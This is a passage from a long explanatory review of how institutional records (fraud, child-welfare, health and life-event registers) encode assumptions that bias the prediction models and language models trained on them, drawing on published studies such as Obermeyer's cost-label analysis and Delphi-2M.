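France's benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes.

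Sweden's social insurance agency had stopped using one of its fraud models by late 2025, while the privacy regulator was looking into it. Journalists had reported a year earlier that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners.

The main evidence for Denmark is older. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Amnesty International studied the country's fraud-detection algorithms between May 2022 and April 2024 and concluded that some treated foreign ties and unusual living arrangements as signs of risk.

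In Britain, an independent review in November 2025 found that official guidance on averaging the irregular earnings of unpaid carers had been wrong for years, leaving some carers with debts they did not owe. Here the problem was too little averaging. Carers lose the whole benefit in any week when they earn more than a fixed limit, so a single week of high earnings can create a debt even if they usually earn well below the limit. Whether averaging is fair depends on the benefit rule it is used to apply, so an auditor has to examine the averaging method and the rule together.

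### Child welfare and the Allegheny tool

A child welfare file usually begins with a report from a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour, so it depends on who was watching the family. Many reports concern neglect, which can be hard to distinguish from poverty. An empty fridge may mean that a parent does not care or that the money ran out. Caseworkers also record how parents respond to them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* cites earlier research that found prediction tools used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to estimate the risk of maltreatment. A mother who disputes an inaccurate report could therefore be rated a higher risk.

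The best-known of these tools is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, the tool gives a score from 1 to 20 to the call screeners who decide whether to investigate. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. Removal is a proxy for serious harm, and it depends on decisions by the county's own staff and the courts.

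The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool treats parenting in poverty as poor parenting. By Eubanks's count, a quarter of the variables in the original version measured the use of programmes for people on low incomes, such as food assistance. Parents with private insurance could get counselling or drug treatment without it appearing in the county's data.

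Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the tool's effect on racial disparities by comparing its scores with screeners' decisions. They calculated that following the scores alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The screeners, who could overrule the tool, reduced the disparity to 9 per cent.

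The county's evaluators, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, reported in 2019 that the gap between Black and white children in the rate of opened cases had narrowed after the tool was introduced, partly because the county opened more cases on white children. They also found that screeners had become somewhat better at identifying children who turned out to need further help.

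These findings are compatible, because the tool could be more uneven than the people using it and still leave them with smaller disparities than they had before. The critics' result is a good reason not to rely on the tool alone, and the evaluators' result is a reason to doubt that removing it would reduce disparities. But the narrower gap is an improvement only if the extra cases involved white children in real danger, whom the tool would then have helped. Otherwise, it only spread unnecessary intrusion more evenly.

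Deciding between those possibilities requires evidence of harm from outside the agency. In 2020, the tool's developers and their colleagues found that children with high scores were also more likely to receive hospital treatment for injuries. This is fairly strong evidence that the score reflects more than the county's own habits. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about poverty, because poor children also have more accidents, and a hospital record of a fall down a broken staircase does not show whether the parent or the landlord was at fault.

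## What health records assume

Hospital records provided an outside check on the Allegheny tool because the county's caseworkers had not written them. But hospital records also encode assumptions, which vary within a single record because hospital staff create each part for a different purpose.

### The layers of a health record

Suppose a woman goes to an emergency department with chest pain. A doctor writes a note and orders a blood test for heart damage. A coder, who may never have met her, turns the note into diagnosis codes, and the hospital sends a claim to her insurer.

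| Layer | Main purpose | What can mislead a model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | Classifying the illness for statistics and payment | A committee decided what counts as an illness |
| Billing claim | Getting the hospital paid | Care that the patient needed but did not get leaves no claim |
| Test result | Helping a doctor decide what to do | There is no result unless a doctor thought the test worth ordering |
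| Free-text note | Informing other staff and justifying decisions | The facts come mixed with the author's opinion of the patient |

A gap in the record can also reflect a judgement. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) points out that a test may be missing because the clinician considered it unnecessary, and that staff enter some diagnoses only when an insurer requires them. If doctors are slower to suspect heart attacks in women, women's records will contain fewer heart tests and therefore fewer heart attack diagnoses.

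American coding rules also treat uncertain diagnoses differently for inpatients and outpatients. When a hospital discharges an inpatient with "probable" pneumonia, it codes the pneumonia as if it were certain, while an outpatient clinic that suspects the same illness has to code a symptom such as the cough. A pneumonia code from a hospital stay can therefore be weaker evidence of pneumonia than one from a clinic.

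### Diagnosis codes as judgements

Most countries code illnesses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes. American psychiatrists also have their own manual, the DSM. It listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until December 1973, when the board of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove it. Opponents forced a referendum, and 58 per cent of the members who voted backed the board.

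In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to gay and straight men, and experts could not tell from the results which men were gay. This evidence was relevant, but psychiatrists also had to agree on what a disorder was. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the 1973 change that removed homosexuality from the American Psychiatric Association's manual, argued that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired a person's social functioning. After the vote for the change, a contented gay man whose diagnosis had been correct by the manual no longer had an illness, though nothing about him had changed. The World Health Organization dropped the category when it approved ICD-10 in 1990.

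ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental and behavioural disorders. In ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, the World Health Organization replaced it with "gender incongruence", which it placed in a new chapter on sexual health. The organization kept a code because health services and insurers often require one before they will pay for treatment. Deleting a code that stigmatises people can therefore also remove their entitlement to care.

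Countries adopt new versions of the ICD at their own pace, and American hospitals still use a version of ICD-10. The same transgender patient could therefore have a mental disorder in one country's data and a sexual health condition in another's. Developers sometimes group codes by chapter to reduce their number. If they do this with ICD-10, they will group transgender patients with people who have psychiatric illnesses, and the diagnosis sequences used to train a model won't show that the classification has since changed.

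### Race in the kidney formula

Some values in the test-result layer are calculated, and the calculation can include a judgement too. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. The standard American formula from 2009 had the form

eGFR = f(creatinine, age, sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black,

where eGFR is the estimated filtration rate and a low value means poor kidney function. The researchers behind it had found that Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. A common explanation was greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that was weak, and the formula applied one multiplier to everyone whom a clinic recorded as Black.

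In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. If the formula gave 18 before the race term, a white patient would qualify, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood result would not, because the race term would raise their eGFR to 20.9 (18 × 1.159).

In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that left out race. The national transplant network later banned hospitals from using the old formula for its waiting list, and from January 2023 it required them to restore the time Black patients had lost on the list.

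The new formula still has errors. In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared both formulas with directly measured kidney function. The old one typically overestimated function by 3.7 points in Black people and 0.5 points in others. The new one typically underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black people and overestimates it by 3.9 points in others. Doctors can prescribe too small a dose of a drug if the estimate is too low, or delay treatment if it is too high. Adding a second blood test, for cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate and narrows the difference between the groups.

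Older records store the result of the formula, so deleting the race column leaves the multiplier in every stored eGFR value. To remove the multiplier, a developer has to recalculate the values from creatinine, age and sex.

### Cost as a label for need

The best-known study of bias in health data concerns billing data. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses enter programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These algorithms score people on their future needs and, by industry estimates, cover about 200 million people a year.

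In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

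At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

To find out how this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer choice. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

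The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, so cost was its label, meaning the outcome that a model learns to predict. Whether the scores are calibrated, as COMPAS scores were, depends on which outcome one checks. If R is the score, Y the outcome and E an average, calibration requires

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs on average, but they were not equally ill. In the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

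The two results differ because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

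They then trained three new models on the same patients with the same inputs and method, again without race, and changed only the label. This table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
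| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, which is why the study focuses on the label rather than the algorithm's form. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would still have ranked Black patients too low, because their costs were too low for how ill they were.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

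The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The new label partly measured health, so it was likely to do better on a count of illnesses. The test does not show how much patients' health would improve.

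The 46.5 per cent figure also needs care because it comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly, and it counts a mild condition the same as a severe one. But a count of diagnoses misses undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap is larger if Black patients have more of them.

### Doubt and blame in clinical notes

Free-text notes are the part of a health record most likely to teach a language model how clinicians talk about patients. A doctor can write that a patient "took her insulin" or that she "claims she took her insulin", and the second wording is a signal to the next reader to doubt her.

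Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched 13 million notes from a large health system for words that cast doubt on patients, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness). They trained a classifier to read these words in context, because it had to flag "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist".

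Only 0.82 per cent of notes contained such language. After adjusting for age, sex, insurance, substance use, severe mental illness, hospital department and other factors, the odds were 1.29 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients. Because the language was rare, this means it appeared about 29 per cent more often. The odds were lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients. However, clinicians were less likely to describe Black patients as seeking drugs.

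Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, found expressions of doubt in 71 per cent of 54,936 hospital admission notes. The figure is so high because they counted "reports" and "denies", each of which appeared in about 42 per cent of the notes. Doctors routinely write "denies chest pain" to record that a patient has none. "Claims", which is much more pointed, appeared in 0.27 per cent. The adjusted odds for Black patients were 1.21 times those for white patients, which is a small difference when the wording is this common. If 70 per cent of the notes about white patients contained such a word, about 74 per cent of those about Black patients would.

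Other American studies used different word lists and found a disparity in the same direction. In *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), a study of 18,459 patients in Chicago, about 11 per cent of Black patients and 4 per cent of white patients had at least one negative description in their notes, before any adjustment. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (2022) found stigmatising language about diabetes, addiction or chronic pain in one in 40 admission notes, and more often in those of Black patients.

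Stigmatizing language in health records varies with housing history as well as race. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (2026) reports such terms in the records of 3.1 per cent of all patients but 15.9 per cent of those who had been homeless. Part of this gap may arise because sicker people have more notes, and so more chances for someone to use such terms about them.

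*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) compared 366 notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients with 388 notes about other patients at one Boston hospital. Stigmatising language appeared in 62.3 per cent of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5 per cent of the others. Much of the difference came from misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he". Without misgendering, the figure for gender-expansive patients was 41.8 per cent.

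The evidence on misgendering is the stronger part of this study, because the coders could check it against the identity stated in the same note. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because the coders also counted phrases such as "threatening staff" and "medication non-compliance", which may have been accurate, and the analysis adjusted for race, age and language but not for illness. Xue and colleagues found the patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so they missed people whose doctors never mentioned their gender identity.

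Word lists can exaggerate the problem in other ways. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. It compared 66,297 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. The share with at least one listed term rose from 21.4 per cent in the drafts to 24.0 per cent in the signed versions, so clinicians added more of this language than they removed.

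However, the most common term on their list was "control", which doctors routinely use when writing about blood pressure and diabetes. Two words, "states" and "apparently", account for about three-quarters of the net increase in listed terms. Clinicians may have added these to show that a fact came from the patient. They also added "unreliable", "adamant" and "poor historian", but rarely. The study is stronger evidence that AI drafts are not neutral, even after editing, than that clinicians are more disparaging than machines. It did not compare groups of patients.

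Stigmatising notes are hard to find automatically. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained a classifier that worked very well on maternity notes from New York, but its score fell by 44 per cent on notes from other specialties in Boston. Words that are clinical in one specialty can be insulting in another. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, prompted small general-purpose models instead. The most accurate setting caught 94 per cent of the stigmatising notes but also flagged more than half of the neutral ones, including some ordinary descriptions of serious illness.

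There is experimental evidence that the wording affects human readers. In 2018 Anna Goddu and colleagues gave medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about an imaginary man with sickle cell disease, a blood disorder that causes severe pain. The medical facts were the same, but one note used stigmatising language. Those who read that note thought worse of the man and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain.

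### Separating bias from real differences in illness

Because groups of patients differ in health, a developer who removes every difference from the data can do harm. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the average risk score was almost the same for Black patients (52nd percentile) and white patients (50th percentile), so an auditor who checked only for equal scores would have found nothing wrong. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients had 1.2, and the fair correction made the groups' scores less equal.

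Removing information about race or ethnicity can also hide a risk. Asian Americans tend to develop diabetes at a lower body weight than other Americans, so the American Diabetes Association recommends screening them at a lower body mass index. A model without data on race or ethnicity would miss some Asian Americans who should be screened. In 2023 Sara Khor and colleagues found that leaving race and ethnicity out of a model of colorectal cancer recurrence made it less fair to minority patients by several measures.

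Researchers usually try to separate bias from illness by adjusting for diagnoses. In the credibility study, the odds for Black patients were 1.55 times as high before adjustment, 1.46 after adjusting for age, sex, insurance and use of an interpreter, and 1.29 after adding mental illness, substance use and the clinical setting. The last figure could be too high if Black patients were more severely ill in ways the codes did not capture. It could also be too low if clinicians are quicker to diagnose a Black patient with a substance use disorder, because adjusting for that diagnosis would remove some of the bias the researchers are trying to measure.

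Comparison groups can help separate the possible reasons for negative descriptions in health records. Most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, have severe pain and take opioids for it, so any of these could explain why clinicians describe them negatively. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) compared patients who have the disease with patients who share only some of these features. The sickle cell patients' odds of a negative description were 2.46 times those of Black patients without the disease and 1.96 times those of patients with chronic pain, but similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder. This suggests that opioid use matters more than race or pain. It does not make the descriptions fair, since many people with sickle cell disease need opioids.

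Another approach is to use evidence that depends less on a clinician's opinion, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests. Lee and colleagues designed a check for general differences in writing style that counts words such as "a" and "the" as well as words of doubt. If the use of these common words also differs by race, clinicians may simply be writing different kinds of notes, and the difference in doubt words needs another explanation.

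American doctors diagnose schizophrenia two to four times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and many researchers suspect that some of those patients really have depression or the effects of trauma. Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, used a language model to label sentences in the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients. They prompted it to imagine being the patient and reading the note. On average, it labelled 28 per cent of the sentences about patients diagnosed with schizophrenia as negative, against 22 per cent for patients with other diagnoses.

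The share of negative sentences was the strongest predictor of a schizophrenia diagnosis. Black patients were significantly more likely to receive the diagnosis, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for this share. Valentine and colleagues treat negative sentences as a measure of exposure to clinicians' bias, so they see this result as evidence that bias helps explain the racial gap.

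Severe symptoms could produce the same result, because an accurate description of someone in a psychotic crisis is unpleasant to read. Valentine and colleagues reply that the language model refused to label the most explicit sentences, so the worst symptoms may have dropped out of the data. This reply is weak, because the model initially failed to label fewer than 1 per cent of sentences, and about 60 per cent of those were irrelevant or unreadable text. The diagnosis also came from the same visit as the note, so a psychiatrist who had already decided on schizophrenia may have written the note to support it.

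A better test would measure symptoms separately, for example through standard interviews that other psychiatrists rate without knowing the patient's race. If negative wording still predicted the diagnosis among patients with equally severe symptoms, bias would be a much more convincing explanation.

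## What models trained on life histories learn

The risk models in the earlier sections each predicted one thing, such as an arrest or next year's medical costs, but an event-sequence model can estimate the chance of many different events. Most event-sequence models were never trained on ordinary text, so an auditor can be fairly sure that whatever they learned came from the records.

### From five events to a forecast

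Suppose a woman's records contain five events:

| Age | Event | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Finishes school | School |
| 19 | Starts work as a care assistant | Tax office |
| 27 | Has a child | Population register |
| 31 | Receives a diagnosis of depression | Hospital |
| 32 | Starts sickness benefit | Benefits office |

Software first turns each event into one or more tokens. The diagnosis might become F32, the ICD-10 code for a depressive episode, and the job might become separate tokens for the occupation, industry, town and income band. Each event also has a timestamp, usually the woman's age when it happened.

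The tokens then go into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In training, the model receives the start of a life history and predicts the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. To do this, it represents each token as a list of numbers and combines the lists, giving more weight to the earlier events that help most with the prediction.

Words follow one another without gaps but life events do not, so some models also predict the waiting time. Delphi-2M, a model of disease, gives every possible event i a rate λ_i. As long as the rates stay constant,

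P(next event is j) = λ_j / Σ λ_i, and the average wait = 1 / Σ λ_i.

A model that applies this formula to the woman's whole history might give these yearly rates after her fifth event: 0.6 for a return to work, 0.3 for a disability pension, 0.3 for a new diagnosis and negligible rates for everything else. The rates add up to 1.2, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the next event is a return to work, and the average wait for the next event is ten months.

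To look further ahead, the software draws an event and a waiting time at random from these probabilities, adds them to her history and runs the model again. Repeating this produces one possible future. If the software generates 1,000 futures and a disability pension appears in 320 of them, the estimated chance of a pension is 32 per cent.

The benefits office would decide whether this woman received that pension. If the office tightened its rules, the correct forecast for her would change even though her health had not.

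### Three models and their results

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, built life2vec from Danish registers of work, income and hospital care. Two other models cover health only. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M on UK Biobank, a British study of about 500,000 volunteers. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models called Comet on records pooled by Epic, an American medical software company. (Foresight, the model that NHS England paused in 2025, also predicts medical events.)

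| | life2vec | Delphi-2M | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Registers covering about 6 million people, of whom the study used 3.25 million | 0.4 million participants for training | 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events |
| Task | Whether someone aged 35 to 65 would die within four years | Rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and of death | 78 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses and hospital readmissions |
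| Result | C-MCC of 0.41, 11% better than the other methods tried | Average AUC of about 0.76 | Generally matched or beat models built for a single task |

C-MCC is a corrected correlation between predictions and outcomes, where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a person who develops a disease than to one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores in the table come from different tasks, so readers cannot use them to tell which model is best.

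Savcisens and colleagues trained life2vec to fill in some hidden tokens in each life history, then trained it further to predict deaths. Unlike the other two models, it does not generate futures. It learned the correct order of 100 income bands without being given that order. A high income or a managerial job moved its predictions towards survival. Being male, being a skilled worker or having a mental health diagnosis moved them towards death.

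Shmatko and colleagues also tested Delphi-2M on 1.9 million Danes without retraining it. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on the British participants, so most of what the model had learned also applied to the Danes. (The 0.76 in the table comes from an easier test, in which the previous diagnosis was often only weeks old.) For diabetes, the model did worse than a single blood test. According to *TWICE* (2026), a study of intensive care patients, other researchers have since trained a model of the same design on 1.7 million patients at the American health system Mass General Brigham.

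Comet's results improved as the models grew. The largest, with 1 billion weights, predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days with an AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best single-task model. However, it did not beat the single-task models at predicting heart attacks and similar outcomes in patients treated for high cholesterol.

These models are specialised and mostly small. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language model in Majithia and Simperl's unlearning tests. It produces codes and rates, so nobody can ask it whether a claimant deserves help. It is therefore good evidence of what records can teach a model, but little evidence of a general chatbot's values. But Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a medical chatbot could one day get its numbers from a Delphi-type model. The chatbot could then repeat any bias in those numbers without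 having been trained on any records itself.

### What Delphi-2M learned from how its data were collected

Shmatko and colleagues looked for such biases in their own model and found several. UK Biobank's volunteers are wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. They also had to be alive to join, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, and the model underestimates mortality at those ages. Diseases that kill quickly, including many cancers, are too rare in the data because people who had already died of them could not volunteer.

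Staff also recorded each person's weight, smoking and drinking at recruitment, which caused a further problem. In the data, the death rate jumps from zero when these entries appear, and a model could easily attribute the jump to them. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues randomly moved the entries' dates by up to 20 years backwards or 40 years forwards. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

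The clearest bias came from combining sources. UK Biobank received diagnoses from family doctors, hospitals, cancer and death registries, and the participants themselves, but not every source was available for every person and period. If someone's hospital records were missing, so were all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates that were on average ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection that doctors nearly always diagnose in hospital, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

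Some of that difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But a person may have no hospital record because they never needed a hospital or because their hospital data never arrived, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases.

The Danish test does not rule out this kind of bias. It compared the model's predictions with hospital diagnoses, so if British and Danish hospitals share a recording habit, predictions that reproduced it would have counted as correct.

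Synthetic data may not remove the bias either. Shmatko and colleagues, who see such data as a way to protect privacy, used Delphi-2M to generate artificial life histories and trained a second model only on these. Its average AUC on real people was 0.74, nearly as good as the original's. If the artificial histories preserve the useful patterns, they may well also preserve the errors caused by missing hospital records.

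### Predicting a record or predicting a condition

All these models predict what an institution will record. The chance of a recorded diagnosis depends on detection as well as on the condition, just as the chance of an arrest depends on detection as well as on the offence. If two people are equally likely to be anaemic but one attends a clinic that records anaemia in fewer of its anaemic patients, a model that predicts the records perfectly will make that person look healthier. When a model predicts no diagnosis, the person may therefore be healthy or may have poor access to a doctor. The problem resembles the use of cost as a label for illness, but it is harder to notice because the label has the name of the disease.

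Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *The Label Is Not the Disease*. UK Biobank tested all participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test, so the researchers could compare the results with the medical records of 186,449 people. They then trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood tests, and used each set to choose which tenth of the people without a recorded diagnosis to test.

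| Blood result in the range for | No record of the condition on joining | Of these, recorded within five years | Cases found by the model trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% fewer |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% fewer |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% fewer |

The last column compares models of the same type with the same inputs, so the difference comes from the training label. Jeong and colleagues used a method that combines many decision trees and is simpler than an event-sequence model. But Delphi-2M also learned from UK Biobank diagnoses, which are likely to have the same gaps.

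The models trained on records appear to have missed more than trivial cases of anaemia. When Jeong and colleagues counted only more severe anaemia, the shortfall grew from 29 to 48 per cent. Some of the missed cases may have been trivial. One abnormal blood test is not a diagnosis, and doctors may reasonably ignore a borderline result. When UK Biobank retested some of the people whose anaemia was still unrecorded, only 26 per cent were still in the anaemic range.

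Anaemia diagnoses were missing more often for the richest participants and for white participants. Over five years, doctors were 11 percentage points more likely to record anaemia in the poorest fifth of participants than in the richest, and 14 points more likely to record it in non-white participants than in white ones. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps. An auditor who assumed that poorer patients always have the most missing diagnoses would have corrected these data in the wrong direction.

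For diabetes, the model trained on blood tests found 89 per cent of the unrecorded cases among non-white participants, compared with 32 per cent for the model trained on records. But to do so, it selected for testing 74 per cent of the non-white participants who had no record of diabetes, and only about 3 per cent of those selected had a result in the diabetes range. The blood test may also read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so even a label based on a measurement can be biased.

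The choice of label also affects how researchers judge a model. The anaemia model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who were anaemic at the time. Waxler and colleagues defined the diseases in their tests mainly by diagnosis codes, so Comet's improvement with size shows that bigger models predict the record better, but their ability to detect illness may not have improved as much.

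For most of the liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diseases in one test, the largest Comet model flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before their diagnosis. But a doctor who suspects pancreatic cancer orders scans and blood tests, and these appear in the record before the diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues say their analysis cannot separate the model's own predictive ability from the effect of doctors' suspicions. They also didn't check whether the models work equally well for different groups of patients.

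A model can also confuse the reason for a treatment with its effect. *TWICE* gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give them to patients whose pressure is dangerously low, so a model trained on the records may predict lower pressure after the drug. The same error could occur with benefits records. If an office assigns a job-search course only to people it expects to struggle to find work, the course will appear to cause long unemployment.

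Generated futures can turn such associations into damaging guesses about individuals. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on a public set of hospital records. They gave it the record of a 48-year-old who had come to an emergency department with a history of falls and gone home soon afterwards. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31 per cent of the futures it generated, though nothing in the record pointed to drinking. This was one of the worst cases they found, and they could not immediately tell whether the model had learned a false association or memorised a real patient. When they gave the model only basic details such as age, none of the sensitive diagnoses they checked reached their threshold of 30 per cent of futures.

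The model also generated rare codes less often than they occur in the real data. A planner who relied on its simulated futures would therefore underestimate how many people will have rare conditions.

The Danish register study and the Comet study both left out people who had little contact with institutions. Savcisens and colleagues required at least 12 payments of salary, pension or other income in 2015. Waxler and colleagues required at least two face-to-face appointments within two years. Both rules exclude people whose histories would be too thin to learn from, so the results may not hold for someone who lives on a partner's income or cannot afford a doctor.

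Predicting death is a better test of such a model than predicting a diagnosis, because death depends much less on a clerk's or doctor's judgement. But the factors that predict death can still reflect institutions. Life2vec links a mental health diagnosis to early death, for example, but it uses hospital diagnoses, so people who were ill but never went to hospital count as undiagnosed.

### Births in the Dutch registers

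Savcisens and colleagues concluded from life2vec that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed enough data. A Dutch competition suggests that this depends heavily on which outcome is being predicted. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 researchers who tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use registers of family, tax, education, work, benefits and housing for all 5.9 million people in that age group, mostly going back to the mid-1990s. The rest used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

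The competition scored models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall R (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best register model, a conventional combination of decision trees, had a precision of 55 per cent, meaning that almost half the people it predicted would have a child did not. Its recall was 64 per cent, giving an F1 of 0.59. A version of life2vec and a language model, both fine-tuned on the register data, each scored 0.57. A simple formula based on age, education and family situation scored 0.19.

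The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of its lead came from the higher share of parents in the survey. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, its score fell to 0.63, which is not clearly different from the register model's 0.59. The survey model still made smaller errors when they compared the two models on the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether they wanted a child. The registers don't contain that information because no office needs it to run a programme.

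More data of the same kind would probably not help much, because the register model hardly improved after the first 100,000 people. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that even a model with all the relevant facts would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register population. Actual scores were far below that range, so much of the difficulty must come from missing information, imperfect methods or kinds of chance that the simulation left out. Data on medical treatment, which the registers excluded, might have helped.

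The result covers one outcome in one country, and other events may be easier to predict. But a developer who claims that a model can predict people's lives because it was trained on millions of complete records should have to show this separately for each outcome.

### Life histories in a language model

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, instead started with a general language model of 24 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the lives of 65,606 people, written out as structured text with job titles and diagnoses in words rather than codes. The data came from a long-running German household survey, not administrative records, but they cover many of the same events.

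Given part of a life history, the model predicted the right type of next event 61.6 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the best conventional method (58.2 per cent). It was much better at predicting timing, and got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3 per cent of cases, against 15.0 per cent.

The model also estimated people's incomes from their life events, age and gender. Its estimates for women dropped when they had a child and recovered slowly, while those for men kept rising. Liu and colleagues stress that nobody gave the model a rule about mothers' pay, but they had trained it on the survey's actual income figures, which contain the same gap.

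Some of the model's apparent knowledge may come from the researchers. When the survey did not show that someone had retired early, Liu and colleagues added a retirement at 67, the statutory age. A model trained on these histories will tend to predict retirement at 67 partly because the researchers added those retirements.

Using a language model also removes the main advantage of event-sequence models for an auditor, which is that they are trained only on the records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gender pay gap in the model's answers comes from the German data and how much comes from stereotypes in its pretraining text. Comparing the model's income estimates before and after fine-tuning would help to separate the two.

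## How assumptions in text can reach a language model's judgements

Event-sequence models usually learn from records alone, but a general language model learns from records together with novels, news and forum posts. If it judges a benefit claimant harshly, any of these could be the source. Value transfer is a change in a model's judgements caused by normative assumptions in its training data. There is good evidence of it in models trained entirely on old text, and fairly good evidence that values from pretraining can survive later training. The evidence about administrative records in particular is much weaker.

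### Four possible mechanisms

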